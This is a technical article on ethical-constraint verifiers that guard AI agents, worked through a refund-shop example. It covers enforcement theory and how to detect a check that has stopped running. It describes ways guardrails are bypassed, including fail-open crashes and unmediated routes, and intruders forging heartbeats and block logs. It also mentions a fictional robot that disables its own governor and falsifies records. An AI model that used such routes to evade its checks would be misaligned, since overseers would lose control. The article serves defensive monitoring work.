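# Ethical-constraint verifiers in AI systems: design, bypass indication and detection of a check that has stopped running

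## What an ethical-constraint verifier is and how it can stop working

An ethical-constraint verifier is a component of an AI system that checks what the system is about to do or say and blocks it if it breaks a stated ethical, legal or policy rule. The rule may be narrow (refunds go back only to the account that paid) or broad (no content that encourages self-harm). Recent verifiers are mostly built around language models, the systems behind chatbots, and in particular around agents. An agent is a program in which a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software to send a payment, change a booking or delete a file. Vendors and researchers also call verifiers guardrails, content filters, policy gates and gateways, among other names.

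The idea of an ethical-constraint verifier is older than language models. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace it to the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's group designed for autonomous weapons, a separate module that intercepted proposed uses of lethal force and vetoed those that broke a constraint. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, explain that designers keep such a module separate so that it can stay simple and predictable while the system around it grows complex and hard to analyse. But they also point out that if the ethical component sits "adjacent to" decision-making, the rest of the system still works after someone removes it. For example, a customer service agent that has lost its verifier continues to answer customers and pay out money.

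### The decision pipeline

A decision pipeline is the chain of steps from an input, through the AI model, to an action or answer. A pipeline with a verifier has four parts. The model proposes an action. The verifier checks the proposal against its rules and returns a verdict of "allow", "block" or "could not decide". Separate code at the enforcement point then applies the verdict by releasing or stopping the action. A log records the proposal, the verdict and the outcome. Any of these parts can fail while the others keep running.

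*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for example, describes guardrails that intercept each tool call before execution. They receive the agent's current plan and the call's arguments, and return pass, block or corrective feedback. After feedback, the agent may try again. Once it has used up its retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the whole history. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime for such agents that can also ask a person to decide. The runtime's decision function takes the tool, the arguments, the current state of the system and the active policy, and returns allow, prompt (ask a person) or deny.

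In *VeriGuard* (2025), a separate function takes the agent's data, which may be unstructured, and extracts the facts that the rules need. In the experiments, a language model did the extracting. A verifier can therefore receive the wrong facts even if its rules are faultless.

In this invented example, an online shop lets an agent issue refunds under three rules: money goes back only to the account that paid, a refund above a set limit needs a person's approval, and no message may misstate a customer's legal rights. The agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and the verifier blocks 0.5% of them, or 50 a day, which is about one every half hour.

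### Where the verifier sits and what does the judging

Only a check that runs before the action can stop a wrongful refund from leaving the shop's account. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace what agents do, calls this kind of check critical for high-impact tools. The check adds delay because every decision has to wait for a verdict.

An output check examines the finished answer before the user sees it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes it as the final enforcement point, which may stop a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent. It suits the shop's third rule but does little for the first two, because the agent may have paid the refund before writing the message. Streaming weakens the check further. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the manual for the filter on its Azure OpenAI service, explains that streamed answers go out in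 segments and stop when the filter detects a problem, so the user may already have read the first part.

A verifier that runs after the fact can only read records. It cannot prevent anything, but it supports audit and repair and can find decisions that no earlier check examined. Many products run verifiers at more than one point. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to the company's Guardrails library, describes one stage before the model call, one in parallel with it and one on the output.

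The judge inside the verifier may be a set of explicit rules, a trained classifier or a second model; the related work in *Think Before You Act* (2026) includes examples of each. Rules can be as small as the short Python conditions in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which check the arguments of a tool call and the state of a database. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) returns a verdict in microseconds without calling any model, and it relies only on facts from real tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's claims. People can also trace how rules led to a decision. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), which covers mental-health chatbots, anyone can recompute a decision from one named rule and sixteen facts.

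A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories. Microsoft uses one to check both prompts and answers for four categories of harm (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity. Classifiers can handle wording that no rule-writer foresaw, but they judge only text. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judges a command to erase a disk by the surrounding words and not by the fact that the command is irreversible.

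A second language model can take in much more context than a rule. The verifier in *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses the policy, the tool descriptions, a map of the permitted workflow and the conversation history. It runs before each reply and again whenever the system intercepts an unauthorised call. This kind of verifier is slower than a rule, and its reasoning is harder to reproduce.

Deployed systems tend to run several of these judges in sequence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual order as a lightweight pattern filter, then a classifier, then validators for business rules and format. This complicates monitoring, because one layer can stop running while the others keep logging verdicts.

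### Two readings of an empty alarm list

If the shop's manager opens the list of blocked refunds and finds it empty, the agent may have made 10,000 decisions without a violation, or it may have made them with no verifier examining them. The screen looks the same in both cases. A stopped verifier is therefore a silent failure, one that raises no alarm and leaves the system appearing normal.

After months of about fifty blocks a day, an empty list of blocks from the refund agent's verifier is suspicious in itself. But an empty list is normal for a verifier that blocks only one decision a month, which may well be the rate for a rule against something grave but rare.

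Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reports a case of the same confusion in a personal-assistant agent. A backup had been failing for 60 days. The operating system had denied the diagnostic tools access, so they kept returning empty results, which the system recorded as "normal/empty". The fix was to give denied access its own label, so that it was no longer recorded as an empty result. Wu both ran the system and classified its failures, with no independent reviewer, so the study is evidence that this confusion happens but provides little evidence of how often.

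### Running and being right

People easily confuse whether a check ran with whether it was right. A check ran if the verifier applied its rules to the actual data of a decision and returned a verdict, and it was right if that verdict matched what the rule, or the purpose behind it, required.

A verifier can run every time and still often be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. It also wrongly blocked about one harmless case in ten. That error rate would block about 1,000 of the refund agent's legitimate refunds each day, twenty times its current daily total of blocks. Rules fail differently, because an enforcement layer with no judgement of its own executes a defective rule exactly as written, as *NOMOS*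 warns. A decision that anyone can recompute may also be a poor one, and *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* states that its results do not establish clinical validity.

Conversely, a verifier that has stopped checking can still appear accurate. If a program that answers "allow" to everything replaced the shop's verifier, it would agree with the working verifier on 9,950 of 10,000 decisions, or 99.5%, so an overall accuracy score would barely change. Better rules or training can correct wrong verdicts, but when verdicts are missing, someone has to notice and restart or reconnect the check.

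### Six ways a check stops

The table shows one day at the refund shop under each fault, assuming that the fault lasts all day and affects every rule, and that the usual fifty blocks are all correct. For the new route, it assumes that a fifth of refunds now take it.

| State of the verifier | Verdicts in the log | Blocks in the log | Wrongful refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10,000 | 50 | 0 |
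| Authorised bypass | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| New route that never calls it | 8,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Crash or timeout, fail-open | 0, or 10,000 false passes | 0 | 50 |
| Verdict that nothing enforces | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Rules or data no longer match | 10,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Hostile disabling | whatever the attacker leaves | whatever the attacker leaves | 50 or more |

No single column of the log shows every fault. Strictly, a bypass is any state in which decisions proceed without the verifier's verdict, whether by intention, fault or hostile act. An unenforced verdict or a mismatched rule is not a bypass, since a verdict exists, but the money still goes out in both cases.

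In an **authorised bypass**, someone with the right to do so switches the verifier off for maintenance, for a test or because it blocks too much. Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists a "No filters" setting, available only to customers the company has approved. The operators on duty see ordinary traffic and no blocks. The approval may be recorded in a form or ticket they haven't read, and the bypass can stay in place after the reason for it has ended. The indicator for this case is a bypass flag on their screen, which signals that the verifier is out of service or that decisions are skipping it.

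**A new route may never call the verifier.** Suppose a developer adds a nightly job that pays refunds directly through the bank's interface. The verifier still works and its log is full of correct verdicts, but none of them are about the new job. The drop from 50 blocks to 40 is small enough to pass for a quiet day. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world and works out which of them each placement of a control would check. Five paths bypass every placement above the kernel, the core of the operating system, including a process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended and a job that the agent hands to a scheduler.

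They then ran 15 test actions against real products, with a sensor in the kernel independently recording what happened. With two controls combined, the agent software's own permission checks and a gateway in front of its tools, all seven tool calls received a verdict, but the other eight actions took effect without one in every run. The one kernel-level product they tested also missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls. The test actions covered only four of the 15 paths on the map, and they assessed the other 11 only by analysing the designs. An operator can detect this fault by measuring coverage, the share of decisions that pass through the verifier, which requires a count of decisions from a source other than the verifier.

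When a verifier crashes or times out, the pipeline can either let decisions proceed unchecked (fail-open) or stop them (fail-closed). *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps coding assistants from leaking confidential data, is fail-closed throughout. It blocks if a classifier takes longer than ten seconds, an answer is unreadable, a network error occurs or a verdict is unrecognised. Operators of a fail-closed system learn of a crash quickly because everything stops and users complain.

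Microsoft's filter is fail-open. If it is down or too slow, the request still completes with the usual HTTP success code, and the only trace is an error message in one field of the response. If an application never reads that field, its operators won't see the failure. Failures are even harder to detect by default in OpenAI's library, where a guardrail that fails to execute returns the same "not triggered" value as one that ran and found nothing. Developers can switch on a strict mode that raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe", which could easily mislead readers about what happens when a guardrail fails. Mend, a vendor with a similar library and the same default, adds a separate "execution failed" mark to the result, which amounts to a could-not-decide verdict if the application checks for it.

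tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineer's opinion piece without data, argues that what a system does when its verifier fails is usually a side effect of error-handling code written for other purposes. A heartbeat helps detect a plain crash. The verifier sends a regular signal, and an alarm is raised if the signal stops.

**A verdict that nothing enforces.** The verifier's log looks healthier than any other in the table, with 10,000 verdicts and the usual fifty blocks, but the agent still pays the fifty refunds it blocked. This can be deliberate. Microsoft offers approved customers an "annotate only" mode, which returns the filter's findings and blocks nothing. Mend's *Enforcement* says that its product returns results without raising an error by default, whereas OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes blocking as the default, which developers can suppress. A mode that doesn't block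 is useful while a team tries out new rules, but it becomes dangerous if nobody changes the setting when the trial ends. Only comparing block verdicts with actual payments will then show the problem.

**The rules and the input data can stop matching.** For example, the payment system starts sending the refund amount under a new field name. The rule on large refunds looks up the old name, gets an empty value, finds it below the limit and returns "allow". The operator sees a full set of verdicts, all favourable. Wu documents nearly the same failure in a program that ran safety checks on the assistant. The program read each check's code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, all 67 executed an empty piece of text and passed. Wu's team found them when it deliberately introduced a violation to test a new check and the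 check did not fire. Tests like this are called probes, which are harmless cases that a working verifier must block.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that its own test system was open to a similar fault. A misspelt server name would have silently dropped a verifier, which could have turned a failure into a pass. None of its 76 verifiers had the error, and the system now checks for it. Faults of this class resemble wrong verdicts because the software does run, but they belong with the checks that stopped because the software never compares the rule with the facts of the case.

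In **hostile disabling**, an intruder or insider switches the verifier off and has a strong motive to hide it. The attacker may forge everything the operator sees, including steady heartbeats and fifty plausible blocks a day. Slocombe and Dennis discuss a fictional case from Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, in which a security robot has disabled its own governor module. When it rescues a worker against orders, it alters the control system's memory so that the rescue appears to have been ordered. Another machine later asks why nobody had found the hack through periodic checks of the module. The same question applies to real systems, where a periodic check has to rely on something the attacker could not rewrite. One candidate is attestation, a hardware-rooted signed statement of which program ran.

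## Theory of enforcement: what a verifier must satisfy to be unavoidable

In the early 1970s the US Air Force had its own version of this problem. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a user with legitimate access could write a program that altered the operating system and suspended its security controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson gave three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

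- Every access goes through the check, with no exceptions ("always invoked"). This is also known as complete mediation.
- Nobody can tamper with the check.
- The mechanism is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The size requirement supports the other two, because people must understand all of a check to establish that it always runs and always works.

Anderson's example of a system that failed all three was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

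Anderson also noted that programs exempted from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

### The three requirements at the refund shop

For the refund agent, whether the verifier is "always invoked" depends mostly on who can issue payments. Only the enforcement point should hold the credentials that the bank accepts. If the agent, a support script or the nightly job from the previous section holds a copy, it can send money without a verdict. The shop may exempt the nightly job, but by Anderson's rule it must then protect and analyse that job as carefully as the verifier.

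To make the verifier tamper-proof, the shop has to deny the agent write access to the rules, the refund limit, the list of active rules and the log. It also has to protect the facts the rules use. If the agent can edit the record of which account paid, even an unaltered verifier will approve a refund to the wrong account.

Two of the shop's three rules easily meet the size requirement, because comparing two account numbers and checking an amount against a limit take only a few lines of code. The third, deciding whether a message misstates a customer's legal rights, probably takes a language model, which nobody can test completely. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) handles this by having the language model only propose actions in a fixed format, while a small audited program makes the final decision on anything that affects the outside world. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*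 (2026), a design for approving changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, acknowledges that its gate enforces the approval procedure but the judgement behind each approval stays probabilistic. A small gate at the shop could likewise guarantee that no message goes out without a favourable verdict, but not that the verdict was right.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

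Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor must judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs, cannot use information about the future, and must make any rejection within a finite number of steps.

The rules that fit within these limits are called safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing may just as well be a breach of privacy. If P is the set of runs that obey the rule, then P is a safety property when every run σ outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation τ can repair:

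σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, every finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce every safety property.

A hospital agent might have the rule "never disclose health data", meaning that no message containing part of a patient's record may go to anyone outside the care team. The agent opens a record, drafts a reply and tries to send it to the patient's employer. Sending it would break the rule, and nothing the agent did afterwards could undo that. The monitor detects the attempt and halts the agent before the message is sent. In Schneider's almost identical example, a monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and allows messages only in the first.

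The same rule has a wider meaning that a monitor cannot enforce exactly. Suppose the agent answers "no results on file" for most patients, but "I can't discuss that" for patients with a positive test. Neither reply contains health data, but an employer can learn the result from the difference between them, and a monitor that judges one run at a time cannot detect that difference. Schneider classes such rules as information-flow policies, which are not safety properties. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, for example by requiring the same refusal to every outsider, but the stricter rule also blocks harmless answers.

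The rule "always tell the patient in the end" is a liveness property. Suppose a scan shows a tumour, and a week later the agent still has not told the patient. It has not yet broken the rule, because it could tell the patient on day eight. The same is true on every later day, so the monitor can never call the run a violation. Halting the agent would only guarantee that it never tells the patient. Schneider makes the same point about a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but a seller that stops acting has broken no rule the monitor can enforce.

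### Deadlines

Adding a deadline, such as "tell the patient within 24 hours", turns the requirement into a safety property, because any violation then happens at a definite moment. A monitor that can only halt the agent still cannot enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is halted.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. In one example, a delivery must follow every request within three time units. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the rule has not yet been broken, so the monitor has no reason to intervene. The fourth tick breaks the rule, which the monitor can detect but not prevent.

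Some rules that depend on timing are enforceable. Basin and colleagues also considered a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can enforce the rule by preventing the login. Similarly, a monitor could enforce a rule against asking a patient for consent again within 24 hours of a refusal.

A designer can often replace an obligation with a rule about the order of actions. "The agent may not close the case until it has told the patient" is enforceable because the monitor can block the agent from closing the case. The agent might still never tell the patient, but the case would then remain on the list of open cases.

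### Monitors that insert or suppress actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. They proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

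Such a monitor could hold a letter that a doctor has approved and send it after 23 hours if the agent has not told the patient. This avoids the deadline problem only where the monitor can take the required action itself. It cannot, for example, make the patient read the letter. The monitor must also act when nothing else is happening, so if it has stopped, no letter goes out and the operators see nothing unusual.

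Many of the guardrails in the previous section return a correction and let the agent try again. According to Schneider, a monitor that can either notify the program or halt it can enforce exactly the same policies as one that can only halt it. Feedback may make the agent more useful, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will eventually take a particular action.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents with the same division. The monitor checks each tool call against the whole history of the run, so it can catch violations in which every call looks harmless on its own. It blocks a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step. If an obligation depends on a later step, the monitor judges it only when the run ends.

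### Runtime assurance

Halting is a poor response for a system that cannot safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Control engineers instead use runtime assurance, which switches the system to a trusted fallback. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a safe controller that usually performs less well, and a monitor that selects which controller runs the system.

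Deciding when to switch to the safe controller is difficult. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes two regions. The safe region excludes unsafe outcomes such as collisions. Inside it is a smaller recovery region of states from which the safe controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor has to switch before the system leaves the recovery region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an automatic system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre: the aircraft rolls and pulls up. An aircraft in a steep dive can be too low for the manoeuvre to save it even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

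At the refund shop, the fallback could be a short program that holds the refund and queues it for a person. The recovery region ends when the bank carries out the payment. Holding a refund is usually safe for a few hours, but not past any legal deadline for paying it. For a mental-health chatbot, silence may be dangerous, so a fixed message with a helpline number would be a better fallback.

Engineers disagree about how much of this they must verify in advance. Some require a heavily verified fallback, monitor and switch. Others drop this requirement for the fallback and check its commands while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proved that such checks can keep a system safe even if the fallback is itself a neural network that occasionally gives unsafe commands.

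Runtime assurance appeals to AI developers because they often replace their models. As the draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes it, the safety argument should attach to the gate, so that developers can retrain or replace the model behind it without redoing the argument. But the paper contends that nobody had stated precisely when this holds, and that a widely used certification pattern violates those conditions.

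It clearly works in some cases. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) discusses a robot in Blocksworld, a simple planning problem about blocks. A validator approves a plan only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot carries out only valid plans, however many invalid ones GPT-4 proposes. The rules of Blocksworld are completely known, but ethical rules seldom are. No equations of motion predict when a conversation is about to mislead a customer, so nobody can calculate a recovery region for it. The same paper warns that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict. *ADMITBench* (2026), which borrows the separation between proposer and checker to evaluate language models' advice for industry, states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees.

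The guarantee also depends on the checker running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the monitor and the safe controller execute in every control cycle. The original design protects against faults in the complex controller, but that protection is lost if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the safe controller.

### What the guarantees assume

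All of these results guarantee that no violation gets through, provided that the verifier examines every action, keeps running and has the right policy. If any of these conditions fails, the results are still true but no longer apply to the system, and they provide no way to detect the failure.

Schneider listed several such assumptions. The monitor's input must match what the program really does, the program must not be able to alter the monitor, and the monitor must be able to stop the program. He warned that a rule against sending messages holds only if someone has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". At the shop, a rule that defines "refund" as a bank transfer doesn't cover money that reaches a customer as a voucher, store credit or a corrected invoice.

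Recent work on agents makes the same assumption openly. VIGIL assumes that its record of tool calls is complete, so it does not cover whatever a script computes internally. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify when one exact action may receive an execution grant, a permission tied to that action. They state that their specification does not establish complete mediation, which they leave to whoever deploys the system. The guardscope tests in the previous section, in which most actions escaped both controls, suggest how badly this can turn out.

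Testing gives limited evidence that a verifier is unavoidable. Anderson observed that when testers fail to break into a system, the only justified conclusion is that its security is unknown. Similarly, a blocked probe is good evidence that the verifier was working on that route at that moment, but it is no evidence about routes nobody thought to probe.

The theory also does not cover whether the policy is correct. Schneider recommended deriving consequences from a formal rule, testing it on scenarios and building prototypes. These methods can show that a rule differs from what people meant, but they cannot prove that it matches. The 67 safety checks that ran an empty piece of text are an extreme case, because an empty rule forbids nothing and a monitor can enforce it perfectly while allowing everything the intended rule would have prohibited.

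### Why a verifier cannot certify its own operation

A heartbeat from the refund verifier helps only if someone outside the verifier is expecting it. The heartbeat continues if a fault skips the rules but leaves the reporting code intact. An intruder can also forge it. A self-test can catch some faults, but it runs on the same machine as the verifier and often in the same program, so whatever stopped the verifier may also have stopped the test or falsified its result.

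Enforcement theory also implies that detecting a stopped verifier requires a separate component with its own clock. "The verifier returns a verdict within ten seconds" is a deadline rule, like the delivery rule that Basin and colleagues analysed. A working monitor could at best detect the missed deadline, and a stopped verifier cannot detect anything.

The shop can also turn this requirement into the safety property that no refund goes out without a fresh verdict. The enforcement point can apply that rule by itself because it only has to block payments. This is the fail-closed design from the previous section. But the rule then depends on the enforcement point. That can also fail, or someone can set it to let refunds through.

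A watcher that checks the enforcement point can also fail, so it would need its own watcher, and so on without end. No arrangement removes this regress completely, but a small external watcher makes it much less serious. A verifier has to interpret rules, data and perhaps language, while a watcher that raises an alarm when a heartbeat is late needs little more than a clock and the time of the last signal. People can therefore analyse the whole watcher, as Anderson required.

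The watcher must also fail for different reasons than the verifier. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the verifier's downtime comes from a server fault that also stops the watcher, both are down together about 0.11% of the time, about eleven times as often. A second watcher on the same server would hardly help, because the same fault would stop it too.

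Engineers in older fields have met this problem in practice. According to *GURU*, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that the main concern of this kind is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same case for learned components, which remain vulnerable to correlated faults when they are merely duplicated. *S3A* (2012) also separates the hardware, moving the monitor and the safe controller to a dedicated chip so that malicious software on the main processor cannot simply overwrite them.

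A small watcher can check only a little. A heartbeat that arrives on time does not show that the verifier applied the right rules or that every refund passed through it. The watcher can also compare a few simple quantities, such as the number of verdicts and the number of payments, but each added comparison makes it larger and harder to analyse.

The chain of watchers has to end in something that people accept without a further check. Anderson's model, for example, assumed that the hardware worked. The last step can at least be something that fails visibly, such as a lamp that stays lit only while the watcher receives heartbeats. The lamp goes dark if the verifier, the watcher, the power or the bulb fails, but somebody still has to look at it.

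## Calculating how long a stopped verifier can go unnoticed

A warning lamp is useful only if it goes dark soon after the verifier stops. The delay depends on which of four signals operators choose to drive the lamp. Two are the heartbeats and probes described earlier. The third is count matching, in which operators compare the number of verdicts with the number of decisions. The fourth is the block-rate test, in which they look for an unusually long run of decisions without a block.

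Each signal misses some of the faults from the first section. The table assumes that probes cover every rule and enter the verifier at the same point as the agent's requests, and that the bank supplies the decision count.

| Fault | Heartbeat | Probe | Count matching | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised bypass | Often missed | Detected | Detected | Detected after hours |
| New route that never calls it | Missed | Missed | Detected | Missed at first |
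| Crash, fail-open | Detected | Detected | Detected, unless the software logs false passes | Detected after hours |
| Verdict that nothing enforces | Missed | Detected if someone checks the payment | Missed | Missed |
| Rules or data no longer match | Missed | Detected | Missed | Detected after hours |

The table leaves out hostile disabling because an intruder who controls the verifier's server may be able to forge any of these signals.

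### Heartbeats

Heartbeats use little computation and detect crashes quickly. If the refund verifier sends one every 30 seconds and three missed signals raise an alarm, a crash goes unnoticed for about a minute and a half, or ten decisions. But a heartbeat shows only that the process is running. The verifier could have stopped checking refunds, or the agent could have stopped calling it, and the heartbeats would continue.

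*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Some customers' virtual machines lost their network connections, for example because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats still arrived, because these signals travelled over a local link through the host computer rather than the broken network. The monitoring system therefore rated the machines healthy until a customer complained. The paper uses "gray failure" for any case in which at least one user finds a system failing while its own monitoring reports it as healthy.

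*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examined 100 failures in which part of a server program stopped working while the rest continued. In 48 of them, some function was stuck although the program could still answer heartbeats on time. One case involved ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs across many servers. Its leading server answered the health query "RUOK" with "IMOK" while an example client could not write any data. The study excluded complete crashes, which heartbeats detect well, so it doesn't show how often heartbeats fail overall.

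The same paper mentions an eight-hour outage of Microsoft's Office 365 mail service, which began when an antivirus module got stuck on a suspicious message. Users noticed because the stuck check held up their mail. If the mail server had been set to fail open, mail would have kept flowing unscanned and the server's heartbeat would have looked normal.

Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several health indicators instead of one. The refund verifier's heartbeat could include the number of rules it has loaded and the time of its last verdict. A stale timestamp would show that nothing was calling it. But the extra data would not have exposed the 67 empty safety checks in Wu's study, because all of them had loaded and were returning verdicts.

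### Matching verdicts with decisions

Count matching measures coverage directly. The shop compares the number of payments the bank reports each day with the number of "allow" verdicts from the verifier. On a normal day both counts are 9,950. If a new nightly job sends a fifth of the refunds around the verifier, the bank reports about 2,000 payments without a verdict. If the job spread its payments evenly over the day, an hourly comparison would find the gap after about 80 unchecked refunds.

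Comparing totals can be misleading because a refund that the agent submits twice produces two verdicts. A hundred such duplicates would hide a hundred payments that never had a verdict. It's safer to give each decision an identifier and match the records one by one, which also reveals any payment that went out despite a "block" verdict.

The method works only if the verifier records a verdict even when it finds nothing wrong. The engineer's essay *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* describes a scanner that searched code for passwords before each commit, the step that saves a change. The scanner got its search patterns from a helper program. When the helper failed, the scanner received an empty list, searched for nothing and let the change through. The failure depended on which of three installed copies of Python ran the helper, so the scanner worked in ordinary sessions and failed in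 others. In the repaired version, the commit stops unless the scanner produces an explicit success marker. A daily check of the whole chain also limits an unnoticed failure to one working day.

A complete set of verdicts can still be worthless. If the refund rule reads an empty field and approves everything, the counts match perfectly.

### The block-rate test

The shop's verifier normally blocks 0.5% of decisions, so a long run without a block suggests that something is wrong. Let p be the block rate. A healthy verifier passes a single decision with probability 1 − p. If decisions are independent and p stays constant, it passes n decisions in a row with probability

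P(n passes in a row) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005, 600 passes in a row have a probability of about 4.9%. The shop makes 600 decisions in 86 minutes. Bringing the probability down to 0.1% takes about 1,380 passes in a row, or 3.3 hours.

That 0.1% is the chance that a healthy verifier stays quiet for that long after any one block, not the chance that a quiet verifier is healthy. The shop has about fifty blocks a day, and each one starts a new run, so an alarm set at 600 passes would go off about 2.5 times a day with nothing wrong. An alarm set at 1,380 passes would still do so about 18 times a year. If the verifier fails silently once a year, 18 of every 19 of those alarms are false, and staff will probably learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold to about 1,960 passes, or 4.7 hours, cuts the false alarms to roughly one a year.

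The test is much slower for rare violations. If a rule blocks one decision in 100,000, the same 0.1% threshold requires about 690,000 passes, or 69 days. At that threshold, n × p is always about 6.9, so under either rule a verifier that stops right after a block misses about seven violations before the alarm. A shop can survive seven wrongful refunds, but seven grave violations are far too many, so rules against them need probes.

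A new verifier has no known block rate, but the same formula gives an upper limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If a new verifier has passed 10,000 decisions without a block, its true block rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or three blocks a day. In that case, an empty list after one day is weak evidence of a fault.

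Real traffic often breaks the independence assumption, since fraudsters may submit wrongful refunds in batches. If the shop's fifty daily blocks come in five bursts of ten, a healthy verifier has about a 50% chance of passing 1,380 decisions without a burst, instead of 0.1%. The block rate can also change. If a sale brings in many small, legitimate refunds and p falls to 0.1%, a run of 1,380 passes has a probability of about 25%. The shop can reduce these errors by estimating p separately for each hour and type of refund, or by setting the threshold from the longest quiet periods in its own records. Hospital researchers have tried more complex statistical methods on real alert data.

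Partial failures are harder to detect. When the nightly job handles a fifth of the refunds, daily blocks fall from 50 to 40, and a working verifier blocks 40 or fewer on about one day in twelve. Over a week, 280 blocks instead of the usual 350 would be difficult to attribute to chance.

### The interval between probes

Operators can run probes without waiting for a real violation. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, has long studied how often to run such tests. A shutdown valve may sit idle for years, and if it sticks open, nobody finds out until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. Engineers therefore run proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal hidden failures.

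Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the share of time for which such equipment is out of action without anyone knowing. Let λ be the rate of undetected failures and T the time between tests. If failures occur at a constant rate and each test restores the equipment to full working order, the probability that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). For small values this is close to λt. Averaging over the interval gives

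U ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

where U is the average unavailability. The division by two reflects that a failure can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval.

The next table applies the formula to the refund shop, assuming one silent failure a year and a probe that reveals every such failure.

| Time between tests | Average time unnoticed | Unchecked decisions | Wrongful refunds paid |
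|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | 35,000 | 175 |
| One day | 12 hours | 5,000 | 25 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | about 210 | 1 |
| Ten minutes | 5 minutes | about 35 | 0.2 |

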